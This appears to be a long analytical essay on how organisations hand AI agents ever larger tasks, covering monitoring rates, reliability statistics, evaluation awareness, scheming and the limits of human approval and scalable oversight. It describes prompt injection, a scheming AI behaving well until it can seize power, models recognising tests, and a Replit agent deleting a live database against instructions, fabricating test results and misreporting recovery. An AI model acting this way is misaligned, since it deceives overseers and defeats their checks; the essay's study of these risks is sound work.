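In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reached a person. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, so the low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors fail to catch them when they don't.

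METR examined Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion that AI capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence could support several interpretations. Even the low end would mean that AI is speeding up the arrival of its successors, leaving people less time to test them.

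### Competition

Companies may expand AI's work even when they see the danger, because they expect their competitors to do it anyway. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic tells investors in its stock market listing filing that each version of Claude helps to build the next, "further strengthening our leadership position", but that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk. Valued at the prices customers pay, Anthropic's own use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026.

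The filing shows that Anthropic considers rapid internal use of AI a selling point. It doesn't establish how large the advantage is, because a company selling shares has a reason to play up its advantages.

Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If every laboratory believes this, they could all carry on even though they would all prefer to slow down together. As a solution, Anthropic proposes a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down and verify that the others have done so.

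Competition can also make it harder for outsiders to check what is happening. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Military competition is central to Christiano's story, but there is less evidence that it is driving the expansion today. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to lead people to use AI for higher-stakes work, including some defence applications, and to give it access to more resources and wider permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Their argument is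 theoretical, and they put no probability on it.

### Trust built by use

Anthropic's February study suggests that users' trust may grow with experience. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they were still overseeing Claude but had switched from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it run and stepping in when it went wrong.

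That is plausible, but users often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32 percent of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7 percent happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A higher rate of interruptions therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

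The comparison could also exaggerate how much people change. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with agents from the start. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

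### Dependence

Once AI does most of a job, an organisation may struggle to take it back. Anthropic is an early case. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior staff among its new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The figures come from the company's own study, which wasn't an experiment. Anthropic was also growing quickly and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause.

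Similar changes may be happening elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes "de-skilling", in which AI takes over large parts of jobs such as data entry and IT support.

A shortage of junior staff today could become a shortage of experts later, and expertise matters most when something goes wrong. In the follow-up study of Claude Code, experts reached a verified success in 15 percent of sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, while novices did so in 4 percent. Anthropic also found that, across all sessions, people with a moderate understanding of the task did nearly as well as experts. So an organisation might not need many world-class specialists, but it would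 need people who have had the chance to learn the work.

This evidence does not show that Anthropic can no longer manage without AI. Its agents depend heavily on people and spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. That waiting is a reason to supervise them less. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half of the working week, iXBT reports, so a manager could get more work from the same staff by having them read less of Claude's output.

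### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also lower their standards without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

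NASA had known for years that the joint didn't behave as its designers intended. Each time a new sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. But each time it judged the risk against its previous decision. If the last flight had returned safely with some damage to the O-rings, slightly more damage didn't look like much of a change. So the standard moved from conservative in 1977 to very risky in 1986 without NASA as an organisation realising it.

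According to Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, "a no-go below 53°F" became "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness" partly because people trusted the O-rings' redundancy. Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a definition that says outsiders can still see the departure from the rules after insiders have got used to it.

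The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025), a software developer, connects the essay to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI reads, such as an email or a web page. For instance, a firm might connect an agent to its email despite the risk, suffer no attack, and then feel safe enough to connect it to its payment system. Willison had worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

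In 2026, the head of HelpAG told Khaleej Times that organisations were forgetting to put basic security controls around AI. His company sells security services, and forgetting a control is different from gradually coming to accept its absence. There is good reason to think that AI users could repeat NASA's mistake, but little direct evidence of an organisation doing so step by step. Such evidence may be hard to find. NASA kept records of what it had considered acceptable, but if a firm never wrote down how much an agent may do, nobody can compare its old standard with its new one.

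Fixing an AI system's mistakes can speed up the drift toward larger and riskier work. For example, a shop might let an AI agent issue refunds of up to $50 and find that it pays some customers twice. The double payments are a good reason to keep the limit at $50. Once the shop adds a check that stops them, that reason is gone. The manager can also point to a problem that the shop found and fixed, so raising the limit to $500 seems like a natural next step.

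But the shop knows only that the agent no longer pays the same refund twice. A customer might be able to talk the agent into a refund for something they never bought, and each such mistake can now cost ten times as much.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will spread much more slowly than the pathway suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products. Adoption depends on how quickly people and institutions change, and the adoption of electricity took decades. They expect adoption of AI to be especially slow where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

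They also argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since a system that makes too many errors is a bad product. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. If they are right, organisations will usually wait for evidence before giving AI higher-stakes work, and the expansion into riskier work will stall where it would be most dangerous.

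Much of the evidence fits this view. Software engineering dominates the use of agents, and Anthropic suggests this is because people can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Stanford HAI similarly finds that AI raises productivity most in structured work whose results are easy to monitor. Even researchers who use AI regularly can be slow to adopt agents. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

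The prediction about human work also looks accurate. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. The share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months, in a field that Stix and colleagues consider high-stakes. An AI company already has the model, the expertise and a strong commercial reason to use its own model in its own research, and it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a medical regulator first.

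The concentration of agents in software engineering also creates risks in other domains, because almost all of them run on software. A bank might refuse to let an agent approve loans but let one rewrite the program that processes them. A count of agents by domain would probably record this as software engineering, although a mistake could affect every borrower. The CrowdStrike outage reached airlines and hospitals through a software update, even though those organisations had not decided to take a new risk.

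Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about agents that make medical or legal decisions directly, at least for now. Their argument is much weaker for agents that write the software doctors and lawyers use, or that help build the next AI model.

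## What does success on smaller tasks show about larger and riskier ones?

After an AI agent has handled thousands of small refunds properly, a shop manager may infer that it will probably handle larger ones properly too, and raise its limit from $50 to $500. Each move to larger or riskier tasks relies on a similar inference. It is often reasonable, and employers reason the same way about new staff. But in simple cases we can calculate how strongly a good record supports the inference, and the support may be weaker than the manager thinks.

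### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability of failure, p, on every task, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run would be very unlikely if the agent failed often, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To see how small, we can look for the value of p that would make the run only 5 percent likely:

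(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is the value of p at which n successes in a row would have a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

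An agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure could therefore still fail as often as once in every 3,333 tasks. If a failure costs $100, the bound on the expected loss is $0.03 per task, which few businesses would worry about. If the agent moves to work where a failure costs $1 billion, the same record gives a bound of $300,000 per task. Lowering the bound to $0.03 again would take 100 billion tasks without a failure.

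A task also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If staff check one task in ten and would miss any failure in the rest, the 10,000 tasks count as only 1,000, and the bound rises to about 1 in 333. An organisation that checks less as its trust grows therefore collects evidence more slowly, even though it needs more evidence as the stakes rise.

### Different tasks

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. Independence is doubtful even in ordinary use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore often gives the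 same result. If a company's 10,000 clean tasks are 100 routine jobs done 100 times each, they are closer to 100 trials as evidence about a job the agent has never seen. The bound is then nearer 3 percent than 0.03 percent.

Errors can also cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can make its next diagnosis wrong too. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed two archives of agent activity and found that they could predict errors better by taking earlier ones into account. The analysis was exploratory, and one archive had only 52 incidents in the sessions used for testing. But if errors do cluster, an agent with a low average error rate could still make more errors in one afternoon than its supervisors can handle.

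Expansion breaks the assumption about the task mix because it gives the agent different work. Suppose the 10,000 clean tasks include 10 database migrations, in which the agent moves a live database to a new system. The full record bounds the average failure rate at 0.03 percent, but with only 10 successes, the failure rate on migrations could still be as high as 26 percent. If the company makes migrations a tenth of the agent's work, the overall failure rate could be 2.6 percent, more than 80 times the old bound, even if the agent is as good at each kind of task as before.

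Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

### The limits of testing

Even if the environment never changed, testing could not show that a complex program is safe enough for the most dangerous jobs. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

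Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer with no prior opinion of a program should become after watching it run without failure. After t hours without a failure, the observer should think it 50 percent likely that the program will run for another t hours without one. Being 50 percent confident that it will run for a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with strong reasons for confidence needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

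AI agents can accumulate operating hours quickly because many copies can run at once. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working at any one time in August would together reach a billion hours in less than four years. But by then the company would probably have replaced the underlying model several times and given the agents different work.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much a developer's earlier successes should raise our confidence in its next product. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, that leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next one isn't safe. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new product is similar to the previous ones.

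Repairs improve reliability, but with diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A long history of repairs is good evidence that the common faults are gone, but the rare ones matter more as the stakes rise.

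Engineers have other sources of confidence, such as simple designs, small changes to products they already trust, and mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini found that these helped only modestly with complex software. They would probably help even less with a large AI model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line and a new version may differ from the old one in ways its developers didn't plan.

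This argument is more than 30 years old, but it concerns how much evidence people can collect, and better statistics can't increase that amount. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

One option is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. The plant had to be safe enough even if the software failed that often, which generally required separate safeguards. An organisation could treat an AI agent the same way, but it would then have to keep the safeguards however good the agent's record became.

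### What a task horizon measures

Success on short tasks is also limited evidence about long ones. The best-known data are METR's task horizons. To measure a task's length, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or completion times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success.

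An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on METR tasks that take a person 16 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't show that the agent can do half of all jobs that take a person two working days, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for somebody new to the project, and an employee who knows it well might finish sooner. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

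The biggest omission from METR's tasks, for this pathway, is high stakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes. On a typical programming task, an agent can break something, notice and try again, but it may not be able to recover a mistaken payment. A longer horizon is therefore evidence about the size of the tasks an agent can handle, but hardly any evidence about how safely it handles high-stakes ones.

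### The half-life of an agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. In his model, a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task.

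Write h for the 50 percent horizon and T for the length of the task in human time. The chance of success is then:

S(T) = 2^(−T/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. We can also turn the formula round to find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, it gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
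| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take two days would be 99.9 percent reliable only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Ord estimated that the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does, assuming horizons double every seven months. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

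The model fits some agents better than others. It predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon will be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. The model therefore predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

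Some of this gap could be noise. The news site Aigazine reports that the confidence interval for the 50 percent figure was just under two hours to over 20 hours. But even with a two-hour horizon, the model would predict about 39 minutes, so it seems to overestimate how long a task this agent can complete with high reliability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail at the next moment. A new analysis had used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall, and found that it fell for every model. If the hazard falls, more failures happen early, so agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. With Ord's typical value for the curve's shape, the 99 percent horizon of our 16-hour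 agent drops from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds.

Ord reports that METR's own curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, but that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

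The hazard can fall over time even if no task becomes safer as it goes on, because the agent may be working on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which 50 are so easy that it never fails, while each of the other 50 has a 50 percent chance of failing in every hour. In the first hour, 25 of the 100 tasks fail. In the second, about 12 of the remaining 75 fail, and in the third, about 6 of the remaining 63. The failure rate falls from 25 percent to about 10 percent because failures remove hard tasks from the mixture. A falling hazard therefore may not justify trusting an agent more, and supervising it less, in the eleventh hour of a task because it worked well for the first ten.

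Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these two explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same tasks to try to separate them. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model, and for five leading models in METR's original data, the hazard seemed to rise. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in METR's newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI tools. Still, until better evidence appears, the fact that an agent has worked well for ten hours is a weak reason to stop checking its work in the eleventh.

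### The newest figures

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first paper, but METR finds them harder to measure. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where its limit was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

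METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they need some caution. If the horizon is 40 hours, Ord's original model gives a 99 percent horizon of about 35 minutes, and the Weibull model gives about two minutes.

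The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that agents handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. If so, AI may take over large tasks more slowly than the charts imply. But an organisation that chooses its agents' tasks from those charts would give them work they can't do reliably.

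### A system with a reason to behave well

So far the agent has failed by accident. A scheming system might do well on small tasks precisely because failing would cost it the chance of larger ones, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Bayes' rule shows what a clean record is worth in that case:

odds of scheming after the record = odds before × P(clean record if scheming) / P(clean record if honest)

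If scheming and non-scheming systems would both behave well on these tasks, the probability of a clean record is 1 for each, so a clean record doesn't change the odds that a system is scheming. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of scheming should still think so after 10 million clean tasks. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes a fixed failure rate. A schemer's failure rate could be zero while the stakes are low and close to 100 percent once it has enough power to succeed.

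This argument is correct for a schemer that never makes mistakes, but a real one might make some. Suppose a schemer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away on each task, and an honest system never did anything similar. The chance that the schemer gets through 10,000 tasks undetected is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would reduce the 1 percent suspicion to less than one in a million. If the schemer's chance of giving itself away were only one in a million per task, it would have a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the suspicion would hardly change.

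Good behaviour is evidence against scheming if a scheming system would be too clumsy to hide it, or couldn't tell which tasks are safe to fail. This evidence weakens as systems get more careful and learn to recognise tests. To learn more, people need a situation where an honest system and a scheming one would act differently, and another thousand successes on a small task like handling refunds probably won't provide one.

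### When success does carry over

Some trust in AI can still be reasonable despite these arguments, because AI models generalise. The rule of three ignores this, since it considers only an agent's count of failures. A model that has learned to debug one program can usually debug an unfamiliar one, because many of the same skills apply. METR has also found similar exponential growth in horizons in several other domains, although the lengths of those horizons differ a lot. So improvement in one kind of work is some evidence of improvement in others.

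This reply is good when the new work needs the same skills and people can still tell whether it succeeded. It is much weaker when the work calls for judgement, as METR's November results suggest. It also concerns only what a model can do. A model that has learned to handle refunds of any size might still be cheated more often on $500 refunds, because more people would find it worth trying.

People can learn a lot about large failures from small ones. Suppose an agent tries to send money to the wrong person 20 times in 10,000 tasks, and a separate check stops it each time. If tests show that the check misses one attempt in 100, the estimated rate of wrong payments is 1 in 50,000. That is far more precise than the rule of three's bound of 1 in 3,333, and engineers can study the 20 attempts to learn what to repair.

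Earlier trouble can serve as a warning. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Yan and colleagues note that it had already fabricated data and test results. The significance of those fabrications is easier to see after the deletion than before, and one case can't show how often such warnings precede serious failures.

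Near-misses are useful only if they have the same causes as the disaster people fear, and if people record and act on them. NASA saw O-ring damage on shuttle flights for years before the Challenger disaster and came to treat it as normal. Some failures also have no smaller version, such as those caused by a scheming AI that waits for the right moment and tries not to produce any near-misses before then.

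Reliability has risen along with capability. In Ord's original model, an agent with a one-hour horizon fails 16 percent of 15-minute tasks, while one with a 16-hour horizon fails about 1 percent. The improvement is smaller with the Weibull curve, but still large. An organisation that kept giving its agents the same work would see them fail less often as they improved.

In the pathway, however, the organisation uses each improvement to hand over bigger tasks. If it always gives agents tasks half as long as their horizon, 29 percent of the tasks will fail under Ord's formula. As the agents' horizon grew from one hour to 16, the share of failures would stay the same, but each failure would involve eight hours of work instead of 30 minutes.

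## Where could people lose the ability to check the work?

A clean record on small tasks is weak evidence about large ones, so an organisation that keeps giving its AI agents bigger tasks has to rely on checks. Developers test a model before releasing it, users approve some of its actions, and reviewers judge the results. Other AI systems monitor the work, and managers track figures meant to show whether it is going well. People can continue all of these checks but no longer learn anything from them.

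*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" in AI research as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. A company can choose to leave this gap open, for example to save money. But the gap can also open because people can no longer check the work, in which case more of the same checking may not close it.

### Tests before release

The simplest problem with a test is that the real job may differ from it in a way nobody thought important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. A developer that tested only one kind of prompt would have misjudged how sycophantic the model was on the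 other, even if the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

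The researchers asked the models directly, using the questions that worked best for each one, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. That bound assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the transcripts. All the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other models.

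Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real sessions studied with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mistaken suspicions could also be dangerous. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions have no consequences there, and it could do the same in real work it mistakes for a simulation.

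A developer that counts only a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested can wrongly conclude that newer models recognize tests less often. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.5 after an interaction whether it had been in a test, the model identified 12.5 percent of the tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

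Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent when it didn't. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a model may suspect a test most often when the danger is obvious, which is also when refusing is easiest. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that the test required it to do the task, and did it.

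Experiments that add or remove a model's thoughts about being tested give clearer evidence, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that these thoughts had little effect on the models they studied, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may come from models recognising the test.

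Anthropic's own results suggest that evaluation awareness has a modest average effect on behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, and had limited effects elsewhere. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour, but called evaluation awareness a trend worth watching.

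A modest average effect is reassuring about ordinary misbehaviour, but less so about rare and severe misbehaviour, which could disappear from a test entirely without changing the average much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how easily models can recognise each safety test alongside its results, which would at least show readers which results to doubt.

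An aligned model can pass a test and fail at the job because the job differs from the test. A model can also behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone, if its training happened to reward caution in situations that look like tests. Only a scheming model would recognise a test and behave well to get more power later.

### Approving single actions

A person can approve a deployed model's actions one at a time. This works well for a few actions, but agents take many. Suppose an employee approves 500 actions a day, and one action in 5,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful action about once every ten working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Many people stop reviewing individual actions altogether and let the agent act without approval, as experienced users of Claude Code often do.

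The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people find it very hard to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without use, and they need those skills most in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

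Laboratory experiments support her. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. Those whose system had constant reliability soon became much worse at this than those whose system varied between more and less reliable. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong.

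The participants in these experiments weren't software engineers approving an AI agent's actions, so the size of the effect may differ. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They note that the answer in human organisations depends on the field and the goal, so it is unlikely to be a single number.

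In some domains, AI would work too fast for people to approve each action. The faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. That is nearly 1,500 per second. People could have stopped the loss by catching the faulty software before it ran or by switching it off quickly, but not by reviewing the orders.

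People don't need to approve everything. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people concentrate on decisions, which are rare, and leave the many individual changes to mechanical checks. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database. In Anthropic's February sample, 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. At that rate, only about four of the employee's 500 daily actions would need careful thought.

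This would make approval much more useful, but it has two weaknesses. Someone, or more likely an AI system, has to sort the actions correctly, and harm can build up even from actions that are easy to undo. For example, an engineer can restore a deleted safety test in a minute, but only if someone notices it is missing.

Supervisors could also adjust how much they check according to how the work is going. Yan and colleagues simulated a project that could switch between human direction and an autonomous agent. Human direction gave the best quality and the least volatile results but cost the most, while the agent did the reverse. A policy that switched between them according to recent errors came out in between. They assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly. If errors take longer to notice, more can build up before anyone takes over.

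Approval can fail completely with a well-meaning system, because the weakness is in human attention.

### Judging work beyond the reviewer's expertise

Reviewers can judge a finished result instead of each action, which saves a lot of time. But as agents take on harder work, they may not know enough to tell a good result from a bad one that looks good. For example, a hospital manager can tell whether a new scheduling program runs, but may not be able to tell whether it schedules urgent patients correctly in rare cases.

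Scalable oversight aims to solve this problem by having weaker supervisors, often with help from AI, judge the work of stronger systems. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises other methods, which break a hard judgement into simpler ones that people can make and then combine the answers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model and study whether the model can outperform its supervisor.

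Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then gave each model an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, for each of the two roles. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

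P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. At that gap, they estimated these success rates for oversight:

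| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
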